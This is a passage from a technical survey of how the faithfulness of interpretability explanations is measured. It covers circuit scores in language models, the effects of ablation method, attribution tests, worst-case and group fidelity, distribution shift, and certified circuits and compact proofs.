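The average of the ratios is 3.38, but the ratio of the averages is 1.8/2.05, or 0.88. The second prompt dominates the average of the ratios, even though the circuit's margin is off by only 0.5 on that prompt, compared with 1 on the first. Wu and colleagues' unfaithfulness score of 80 had the same cause. With 24 sentences of each kind, Hanna and Mueller would have got 3.48 from a circuit that scored 1 on 23 sentences and 60.5 on the last. That may not be what happened, but the average alone can't rule it out. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) also averages ratios and says that the scores typically fall between 0 and 1, but they will only do so if the model's margin stays well away from the empty circuit's.

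Averaging the margins first avoids this problem but lets errors cancel. If the model's margin is 3 on both prompts and the circuit's is 5 on one and 1 on the other, both average 3 and the score is a perfect 1. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues prevent this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) by averaging the absolute or squared gap between model and circuit. In this example, the average absolute gap is 2. That is large for a model with a margin of 3 but trivial for one with a margin of 50, so they judge a circuit by comparing it with random circuits.

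Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the parts that help a model do a task, and reproducing whatever the model does. To score each goal, they plot the usual faithfulness score against circuit size, using ten sizes from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The score for the first goal, CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio), is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The score for the second, CMD (integrated circuit-model distance), is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

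Suppose one method's circuits score 1.5 at nearly every size and another's always score 1. The first method scores better on CPR (about 1.5 to 1), and the second scores better on CMD, where lower is better (0 to about 0.5). The first method's circuits may be a good guide to what helps the model, but they overstate how well it performs. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding components that hurt performance, because including these lowers a circuit's score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calculates CMD from a ratio of averages, so errors on different prompts can still cancel before the absolute value is taken.

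### The effect of the ablation method

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues list six choices in any ablation test:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them
- what to use as replacement values
- which word positions to ablate
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to an altered one
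- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

They then retested GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. The researchers who found it had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's margin when they ablated whole components, used averages as replacements and distinguished between word positions. Ablating connections instead raised the score substantially, while ablating every word position lowered it. Using values from another prompt also lowered it, but that difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The combination closest to the circuit's description, which specifies connections and word positions, had a median score well over 100%.

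Using more prompts to calculate the averages also raised the score. For a fixed method, the middle half of the scores on single prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

The score of the empty circuit, where the whole model is ablated, can also change with the ablation method. Pythia 2.8B can predict which of three sports an athlete plays. If averages replace all its activity, it is right about a third of the time, which is the same as guessing. If the values come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it is right 0% of the time, because they push it towards that other sport. In two GPT-2 small tasks, Shi and colleagues found that ablating the whole model with values from altered prompts did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This didn't happen when they used zeros.

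Miller and colleagues use a tiny network compiled from a known program to explain why no single way of replacing a connection's values is correct. One of the network's connections carries only the position of each symbol in the input. Replacing its values with zeros erases the positions, so the connection has to be in the circuit, but replacing them with values from another input leaves the positions intact, so the circuit can do without it. An earlier study tested three automated methods for finding circuits on this network and a similar one, and concluded that all three made mistakes. But its list of correct connections assumed zeros, while the methods used values from other inputs. When the list also assumed values from other inputs, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

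So the ablation method partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the name-completion circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation suits someone who takes it for granted that the model produces a name and wants to know how it picks the right one.

Later work has standardized some of these choices. Mueller and colleagues specify which other prompt supplies the replacement values for each prompt in the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used their two scores. Some researchers now repeat their tests with a second replacement method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its tests with averages as the replacement values, because zero is an arbitrary value for a network.

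Scores still depend on which values replace the parts left out of a circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing Python documentation using values from altered prompts. With averages instead, circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), good scores were much easier to get with values from a paired prompt than with averages, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying. A paired prompt supplies the right value for anything the two prompts share, so a circuit can leave out the parts that compute it.

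### Three tests with three different winners

Attributions have the same problem. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common tests. Two of them, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, use the features with the highest scores. As in the loan example, comprehensiveness (the fall in output without these features) should be high, and sufficiency (the fall with only these features) should be low. The third test, infidelity, uses the scores themselves:

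infidelity = E[ (φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

Here φ is the list of scores, I is a change to the input, and s is the model's output. The attribution predicts that the output will fall by φ·I, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.

Their example is a model with four features, A to D. The output is 20 when all four are present. Removing A alone lowers it by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. Infidelity tests these four removals, and the other two tests use each attribution's top two features.

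| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does better on one test. The first predicts the effect of every removal exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The second gives A a score of 2, although removing A lowers the output by 12, and its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4, or 25.5. But A contributes very little without C and D. The output is only 1 when just A and B are kept, compared with 7 for B and C, so the second attribution has the better sufficiency score, 13 compared with 19 for the first (lower is better).

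Changing what is removed can also reverse the ranking within a single test. Computing infidelity by removing neighboring pairs (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and A) gives the three attributions scores of 89.25, 113.25 and 107.25, so the third now beats the second. All these numbers come from a model designed to produce reversals, so they prove that reversals can happen but not that they are common.

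Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why tests might disagree. People may hold rival standards of accuracy. One may require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, while another requires only that removing the named features lowers the output. People may also share a standard but apply it to different claims, such as "these features were enough" and "the output depended on these features". Or they may agree on the claim but estimate the same quantity with different errors.

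They argue that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree because each checks a different claim against the model's outputs. If so, evaluators should choose a test by asking which claim people will take the explanation to make, rather than look for one correct test. For example, a lender needs one test if its notice lists what an applicant should fix, and another if it lists what was enough for a refusal.

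The argument is convincing for these three tests, but it doesn't show that everyone shares one standard of faithfulness. The framework includes only tests that compare the model's outputs on different inputs, so it leaves out the view that accuracy is about the model's internal workings. That view matters for circuits, because two circuits can produce the same outputs in different ways.

### Higher scores for worse circuits

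In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often a faithfulness score picks the worse of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the model. The faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the circuit's outputs and the model's on 100 prompts. The better circuit was the one that more often gave the model's own answer on 100 other prompts, with values from another prompt as the replacement. (For one task, about which year comes later, they counted correct answers instead.)

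The experiment covered four automated methods for finding circuits on four language tasks. For each replacement used in the faithfulness score, the table gives the share of circuit pairs in which the worse circuit got the better score. A coin toss would pick the worse circuit in at most half of the pairs.

| Method | Another prompt's values | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
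| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The misrankings in the first column are small. In the misranked pairs, the worse circuit matched the model's answers only 0.9 to 2 percentage points less often on average, or about one or two prompts in a hundred. The two measures can also legitimately disagree, because a circuit can have probabilities close to the model's and still give a different answer when the model's top two answers are almost equally likely.

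The other two columns compare different ablation methods, because the test of which circuit is better always uses values from another prompt. They show that the methods often disagree, but by themselves they don't show which one is wrong.

Networks with known mechanisms provide better evidence against replacing values with zeros. Geng and colleagues took the correct circuit for each of ten such networks and made rival circuits by swapping some of its connections for others. In one network, replacing the values outside the circuit with zeros gave the rival a better score than the correct circuit in 71.7% of comparisons. On average, those higher-scoring rivals matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the correct circuit did. When the replacement values came from another prompt, the rival scored better in only 1.1% of comparisons, and by a negligible margin.

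The proposed cause is that ablation changes the inputs to the parts that remain. A circuit can then score well because it handles the replacement values, rather than because it works as the model does. To test this, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's normal signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking, including on prompts not used to choose that restoration. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

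This supports the explanation, but the 96% figure makes the repair look easier than it is, because the search could try up to 50 restorations per pair and needed only one to work. The search also covered only misranked pairs, so it doesn't show how often a restoration would make a correct ranking wrong. Geng and colleagues don't propose the repair as a new score, because the restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't compute by itself.

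Switching to another measure doesn't solve the problem. With values from another prompt, scores based on the margin between right and wrong answers misranked 16.4% or 17.6% of pairs, depending on how the margin was measured, and KL divergence misranked 18.0%.

### What a degree of faithfulness can mean

A score of 0.8 describes a circuit under one protocol, which consists of a set of inputs, an ablation method, a measure of success and an order of averaging. Approximate causal abstraction requires similar choices. Within a fixed protocol, a circuit that scores 0.8 recovers more of the model's margin than one that scores 0.5, but it doesn't necessarily describe 80% of the mechanism. A difference of a point or two on 100 prompts is too small to justify choosing one circuit over another.

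Cutoffs don't carry over from one protocol to another. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) follows an earlier study in calling a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between a normal run and an altered one. The name-completion circuit would pass with its original score of 87% but fail under some of the other methods that Miller and colleagues tried. A rule with no upper limit would also pass the circuit that scored 3.48, though *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* does report scores above 100% as overshoot instead of capping them.

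*Circuit Condensation* uses the same replacement for all the circuits it compares, and it warns that a circuit's reported size doesn't imply that the circuit would work with everything else set to zero. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the same attention heads under three interventions to show how much the reported effect depends on the intervention.

Changing the protocol can sometimes change methods' scores without changing their ranking. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of finding the backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, replacing the outputs of ablated heads with zeros, averages, values from other prompts or random noise. Ablating one head at a time gave an AUC between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement. The paper's own method, which looks for heads that matter once others are ablated, scored between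 0.94 and 0.97. Neither method has a single correct score, but the paper's method scored higher with all four replacements.

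## Average faithfulness and faithfulness on the worst inputs

Most faithfulness scores are averages over a set of inputs, and an average reveals little about the inputs where an explanation does worst. Let e(x) be the explanation's error on input x. This could be 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, or it could be a KL divergence. If P(x) is the probability of x and S is a stated set of inputs, then

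average error = Σ P(x) · e(x)

worst-case error = the largest e(x) for any x in S

An average can't exceed its largest term, so if the worst-case error is at most 0.1, the average error is too, provided S contains every input that occurs. But a small average error puts almost no limit on how large a rare error can be. An average error of 0.01 means that at most 1% of inputs have an error of 1 or more, but an input that occurs once in a million times could still have an error of 10,000 if the measure has no upper limit, as with KL divergence.

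The loan surrogate "approve if income is high" has an average error of 0.08 and a worst-case error of 1. Percentiles and worst-group scores are compromises between the two. The 95th percentile is the error that 95% of inputs don't exceed. For the surrogate it is 1, while the 90th percentile is 0, which is lower than the average. A worst-group score is the highest average error in any group of inputs. It equals the average error if all inputs are in one group, and the worst-case error if every input is its own group.

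### A million tests of each circuit

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst inputs of three circuits that other researchers had published. One was the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Another, in the same model, completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, in a four-layer attention-only model, predicts which parameter of a Python function its documentation should describe next.

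For each task, they drew 1,000 prompts to test and 1,000 patch prompts to supply the replacement values for everything outside the circuit. They ran all million combinations and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. They also ran a million tests that matched each prompt with a similar patch prompt, because the original studies had done so.

| Circuit | Mean, any patch prompt | Maximum, any patch prompt | Mean, matched | Maximum, matched |
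|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the full model is certain of a name, a divergence of 5.15 means the circuit gives that name a probability of about 1 in 170, and a divergence of 14.64 means a probability of about 1 in 2.3 million. In the worst-case input, Sean went to the house with Tiffany and then gave a basketball to someone. The model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them".

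The name-completion circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Their list of the ten worst pairs is weak evidence, because four involve a basketball and another four repeat one prompt about a kiss. The list is also consistent with the circuit missing components that track gender, since the right answer in all ten pairs is a woman's name, while the patch prompts use men's names.

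The documentation circuit's failures had a clearer source. Seven of its ten worst pairs used the same patch prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit answered "file" although the function being tested had no such parameter.

The later-year circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its top answer matched the model's. Those pairs combined a late year such as 1694, which leaves only five possible answers, with a patch year ending in 01, which allows nearly every two-digit answer. This difference accounts for a good part of the 5.31, since the divergence would be about 3 if the model spread its probability evenly over 95 to 99 and the circuit spread its probability evenly over 02 to 99.

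### Whether free mixing was a fair test

One can object that these circuits were never meant to work with such different patch prompts. In the original name-completion tests, the patch prompt had the same place and object as the prompt being tested. Mixing prompts freely also tests whether the circuit still works when the patch introduces information about a different place and object.

In reply, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that the published account of the circuit describes heads that find names, detect duplicates and suppress them. None of these should depend on the place or the object, and the prompts still follow the same narrow template. This is a good reply to the claim that the circuit fully explains how the model completes the sentence, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that the circuit picks the right name once the rest of the model has determined that a name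 comes next. The failure in the basketball example may have come from the patch, because the answer "them" suits the patch prompt, in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone.

The matched tests help to settle the matter. They reduce the name-completion circuit's mean divergence by nearly 90%, so free mixing greatly exaggerated its typical error. But the maximum is still 8.83, which is 15 times the mean, compared with about 3 times under free mixing. The ten worst matched pairs on the published list are also failures at the task itself. Each time, the circuit's top answer was the person giving the object, as in "Jacob gave a necklace to Jacob". Seven of the ten involved a kiss or a necklace, which is better support for the romantic pattern than the first list. (This list starts at 7.07, not 8.83, so it presumably comes from a different sample.)

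These divergences reflect real failures, because a circuit that names the wrong person is wrong on any measure. Wu and colleagues traced the extreme single-prompt scores, by contrast, to division by tiny numbers.

### How many tests a percentile needs

The maximum of a sample is only the worst error anyone has found, and it tends to rise as the sample grows. A percentile is easier to pin down. To put an upper limit on the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005, an evaluator runs n independent tests, sorts the errors from lowest to highest and takes the one 99.5% of the way up. In general, for the p-th percentile and a margin ε, the probability that the limit is high enough is

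F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

where F(k; n, p) is the chance of at most k successes in n trials that each succeed with probability p. (The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.) Here a "success" is a test whose error falls below the true percentile.

With 1,049 tests, the evaluator sets the limit at the sixth-highest error. About ten of the tests should come from the worst 1% of inputs. The limit is too low only if five or fewer do, and the chance of that is just under 5%. So 1,049 tests give 95% confidence in the limit, whatever the model or circuit. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard shortcut, would require 59,915 tests.

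The million combinations aren't independent, because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. Treating them as only 1,000 tests, which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider an underestimate, gives 93.4% confidence instead.

The guarantee doesn't limit the errors in the worst 1% of inputs. The number of tests needed rises quickly for stricter versions. A limit on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005, takes 31,236 tests. Random testing would almost certainly never find a backdoor triggered by one in 10⁴⁰ application numbers, so ruling one out requires a proof about the model.

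### Fidelity gaps between groups of people

A worst-group score requires someone to choose the groups. In 2022, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, did this with sex and race. They defined two gaps:

- The gap from average is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the worst-off group.
- The gap between groups is the absolute difference in fidelity between two groups, averaged over all pairs of groups.

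For the loan surrogate, whose overall fidelity is 92%, both gaps depend heavily on how we divide the applicants:

| Groups | Fidelity in each group | Gap from average | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By income | 93.3% high, 90.0% low | 2.0 points | 3.3 points |
| By debt | 94.9% low, 81.8% high | 10.2 points | 13.1 points |
| By guarantor | 95.8% without, 0% with | 92.0 points | 95.8 points |

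An auditor who compared only high and low incomes would find little wrong.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets, and explained both models with LIME, SHAP, an additive model and a small decision tree. The table shows the gap from average for the neural networks, in percentage points of agreement between the explanation and the network.

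| What the network predicts | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Most of the large gaps are in the bar exam data. For logistic regression, no gap from average exceeded 3.7 points. The minority didn't always get the worse explanations. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below average, so it must have made up about two-thirds of the people.

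SHAP had no fidelity gaps between groups when it could use every feature, because its scores always add up to the model's output. This guarantees perfect fidelity for every group, so the absence of a gap is not evidence that the scores describe the model's reasoning. When the researchers allowed fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. Shortening an explanation can therefore reduce fidelity more for some groups than for others.

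Fidelity gaps can also mislead someone who uses a surrogate to check a model for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's error in estimating the difference in approval rates between two groups equals the difference between its average signed errors on those groups. The loan model approves 76.9% of applicants with low debt and none with high debt. The surrogate wrongly refuses 5.1% of the low-debt group and wrongly approves 18.2% of the high-debt group. It therefore shows a difference of 53.6 percentage points instead of 76.9, which makes the model look much less strict about debt than it is.

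### Partial remedies, and gaps in language models

To narrow the gaps, the researchers fitted LIME's surrogate twice, the second time giving extra weight to the variations that the first fit had got wrong. With neural networks, this reduced the gaps on three datasets and made no difference on the reoffending data. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. For decision trees, they balanced the number of training examples from each group, which didn't help consistently and made one gap substantially larger. They conclude that users should be told about the gaps that remain.

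Closing a gap isn't always an improvement, since an explanation that is wrong about half of every group has no gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to choose the explanation with the highest fidelity for its worst-off group. This can distinguish between explanations with the same average fidelity. For example, two rules, each with two conditions, both match the loan model on 96% of applicants. "Income is high or there is a guarantor" has a fidelity of at least 95.8% both with and without a guarantor, while "income is high and debt is low" has a fidelity of 0% for applicants with a guarantor. But which rule is better depends on the choice of groups. If we group applicants by debt, the second rule's lowest fidelity in any group is 94.9%, compared with 81.8% for the first.

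Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) later looked for similar gaps in language models in *Gender Bias in Explainability*. They applied six attribution methods to five small models, including BERT and GPT-2, and compared the scores for sentences about men and women. Many of these sentences differed only in words like "he" and "she". Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference, and 54.8% showed an effect that passed their cutoff for a considerable one.

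Those totals overstate the evidence about faithfulness. Three of the seven measures concern complexity or robustness rather than faithfulness, the combinations overlap heavily, and the cutoff of 0.2 standard deviations is low. Two of the four datasets also ask the model to identify gender, so the words that differ are the answer. On the more realistic task of predicting reoffending, 63% of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests showed a significant difference. With gentler versions of these tests, which partly mask words instead of deleting them, the figure was under 40%.

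*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test for explanations that language models write themselves, which needs no access to the model's workings. Researchers ask the model to justify its decision and then the opposite decision, and measure how different the two texts are. If this score differs between groups, the difference may be worth investigating, but two very different justifications can both be false.

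### Groups that nobody knows in advance

Circuits can also work for one group of prompts and fail for another, but prompts have no obvious groupings, like sex or race, to check. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote different versions of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another, using GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared 136 pairs of versions. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. They counted any drop larger than the noise as a failure, so some of the failures may be small.

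Other differences were large. In one task, the model reads which object is in each box and then names the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Good scores in every group can still be misleading. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions and looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Most of the mixed circuit's connections belonged to one of these two circuits, and 28% belonged to both. Someone who looked only at the mixed circuit's scores might conclude that the model handles both tasks in the same way. To avoid this, the researchers cluster prompts by which connections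 matter for each one, find a separate circuit for each cluster, and treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

### Simplified models on new kinds of input

All these scores cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested what happens on a new kind of input. They trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, as in "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model's second attention layer has to find the most recent bracket still open.

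They then simplified that layer using common interpretability methods. One method kept only the few directions in which the layer's internal values varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer detail that the original needed for new patterns.

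Another simplification made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. It was still less faithful there, because someone relying on it would expect the original to succeed on inputs where the original fails.

The researchers found a similar gap in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for one attention head that helps the model copy words from earlier in the code. When the model had to repeat such a word, the version with that head simplified agreed with the original 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on one of the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, so changing the input doesn't always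 expose a fault. All the models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time.

More recent work tries to find explanations that still hold after such changes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that image-model circuits chosen for provable stability kept a more consistent structure than ordinary circuits on most altered image collections.

### Shifting the inputs toward the errors

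The inputs don't have to be new for an explanation's score to fall, because familiar inputs can simply become more common. A theorem from July 2026 by Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, describes how much this matters. Suppose a predictor built from an explanation has nearly the same average loss as the true model, with a difference of at most ε₀. Suppose also that in some region A its loss is higher than the true model's by at least δ on average. Now draw a share λ of the inputs from A and the rest from the original distribution. The predictor's extra loss is then at least

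λδ − ε₀

The result holds because inputs from A contribute at least λδ to the extra loss, and the other inputs can offset at most (1 − λ)ε₀ of that.

If we treat the loan model as the true model, the surrogate has ε₀ = 0.08. Let A be the applicants with a guarantor, for whom δ = 1. Suppose a new advertising campaign brings in only applicants with guarantors, and they make up 20% of all applications while the other 80% have the usual mix. The theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.12. The actual error is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.264, so fidelity falls from 92% to 73.6%.

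Li concludes that a small shift is enough to make any simplified explanation fail, but the same arithmetic shows that replacing a share λ of the inputs lowers fidelity by at most λ, whatever the new inputs are. Changing 1% of applications, for example, lowers it by at most one percentage point. An average match rate is therefore fairly robust to small shifts, although an average KL divergence isn't, because a single divergence can be arbitrarily large. The bigger danger is a large shift, or someone who deliberately submits only inputs from A.

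The proposed remedy is to have language models generate many explanations and combine them. This may reduce errors in practice, but the combination is also an explanation, so if it is wrong in some region, the theorem applies to it too.

### When an average is the better measure

Average faithfulness is a suitable measure when the harm from errors adds up over many inputs. For example, a lender can use the average error to estimate how many of its refusal letters will give a misleading reason, and one very strange application will hardly affect the estimate. Rare inputs may also fall outside the explanation's intended use.

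*Causal scrubbing* tests an explanation by swapping activity that the explanation treats as interchangeable, then comparing the model's average loss with and without the swaps. It compares averages because noise may drive some of the model's behavior, and a test that required an exact match on every input would require explaining that noise, which may not be worth doing. But errors can cancel in an average, and *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples of wrong explanations that pass the test because of this.

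Worst-case scores have a more basic problem, which is that they depend on which inputs the evaluator admits. The name-completion tests used only eight objects, and a ninth might have produced a higher maximum. If we admit every possible string of text, almost any short account of a language model will be badly wrong on some input, so the score won't help us choose between explanations. A narrow set, however, can hide an explanation's errors. "Approve if income is high and debt is low" has a worst-case error of 0 if we admit only applicants without a guarantor, but 1 if we admit even one applicant who has a guarantor. An evaluator who chooses the inputs after seeing the errors can get either score.

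## What it costs to guarantee faithfulness on every input

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so someone can test an explanation on all of them. An image classifier has too many inputs to test one by one, so guaranteeing that a circuit always stays close to it requires a proof that covers a whole region of inputs at once.

### Joining the circuit to the network

In February 2026, Hadad and colleagues, who also distinguished the four kinds of minimal circuit, published a way to do this for small image classifiers. They call a circuit input-robust if

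|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region

Here f_G(z) is the full network's output, f_C(z) is the circuit's output when the rest of the network is set to fixed values, and δ is the tolerance. The region contains every image within a small distance of at least one of a few example images.

The proof comes from a verifier, a program that takes a range of inputs and calculates limits that a network's output can't cross. If the limits are too wide to settle the question, the verifier can split the problem into smaller cases and try again. Verifiers normally examine one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the two:

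1. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input.
2. In the copy, they set everything outside the circuit to zero.
3. They ask the verifier whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ.
4. They run the standard search, which drops components one at a time, and accept each removal only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still passes.

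Using the same input for the network and the circuit can give a tighter bound on the difference between their outputs. Suppose the network computes 3x, the circuit computes 2.9x, and x lies between 0 and 10. Bounding each output separately puts the network between 0 and 30 and the circuit between 0 and 29, so these bounds allow a difference of up to 30. With the same x in both, the difference is 0.1x, which is at most 1.

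The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample or reach its time limit, which was usually 45 seconds in these experiments. If it times out, the search has to keep the component, so a certified circuit may be larger than necessary.

The largest network had 72 filters, each detecting one kind of visual pattern, and sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. Each circuit had to work for three photographs of one class and for every version of them in which no color value changed by more than 0.015, which is almost invisible. The table compares certified circuits with those that Hadad and colleagues found by ordinary testing. Sizes and times are averages.

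| Images | Components in network | Tested circuit | Certified circuit | Tested circuits that were robust | Time to find certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 seconds |
| Airport runways | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 seconds |

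All the certified circuits were robust because the search accepted only robust ones. More usefully, the guarantee added few components. On CIFAR-10, however, certification took about 13,000 times as long as ordinary testing, which took 0.23 seconds.

The comparison understates what ordinary testing can do, because its ordinary tests checked each circuit only on the three original images. A search that also tested altered images, or looked for images on which the circuit fails, would probably have found more robust circuits with much less computation, though without a guarantee.

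The guarantee is also narrower than "100% robust" suggests. On CIFAR-10, it only kept the circuit's score for the correct class within 2.0 of the network's. The other scores were unconstrained, so a certified circuit could still predict a different class from the network. For the handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring all ten scores to stay within 4.0 of the network's. This increased the average size of a certified circuit from 15.8 to 28.1 of 34 neurons.

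Widening the region had a similar effect. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the tested circuits was robust, and the certified circuits averaged 28.8 neurons. That is 85% of the network, so these circuits explain very little about it.

### Certifying the replacement values

A circuit's score also depends on the values that replace the rest of the network, so Hadad and colleagues define a second guarantee, patching robustness, in which the input stays fixed and the replacement values vary. The circuit has to stay within the tolerance for any values the network could produce on inputs in a region. To check this, they run the full network on a variable input and copy its activity into the parts outside the circuit.

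On CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 0.1, only 46.4% of the circuits found with zeros and 33.3% of those found with averages had this property. Certified circuits took about 90 minutes each to find and contained 65.6 of the 72 filters, about as many as the others. For the digits, certified circuits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 in circuits found with zeros and 19.2 in those found with averages.

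A guaranteed circuit can be smaller here because the replacement values come from images very similar to the one being explained. These values are nearly right, so the circuit has little left to compute. Narrowing the region for the digits from 0.01 to 0.005 reduced the certified circuits to 11.3 neurons. In a related experiment that required both guarantees, one certified circuit was empty. The proof was valid but showed only that the region was too small to test anything, and Hadad and colleagues left the circuit out of their results.

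### Proofs that assume the worst about unexplained parts

Another approach is to use an explanation to prove something about the model and judge the explanation by how good the proof is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this with 151 tiny transformers, each of which had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The paper's explanation is that the model's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the model then copies the number with the most weight.

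Each proof consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy for the model and an argument that the model's true accuracy is never below that minimum. The program gives any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover the value that would hurt accuracy most, a method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

Suppose a lender wants to prove that the two-component network follows the loan rule, but understands only the component for income and debt. The proof has to assume that the guarantor component gives the worst possible output for every applicant. The 560 applicants with high income and low debt are still approved, because the guarantor component can only add approvals. Among the other applicants, it could approve those who should be refused and fail to approve those with a guarantor. The proof therefore guarantees only 56% accuracy, although the network is always right.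 If the lender also learns that the guarantor component never turns on without a guarantor, the guarantee rises to 96%.

Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it needs. These are three of the 102 kinds of proof they tried, with the guaranteed accuracy averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | What it checks | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
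| Brute force | Every sequence of four numbers | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | Sequences with at most three different numbers | 0.953 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | Fewer cases, with worst values for groups of smaller numbers | 0.702 | 2²¹ |

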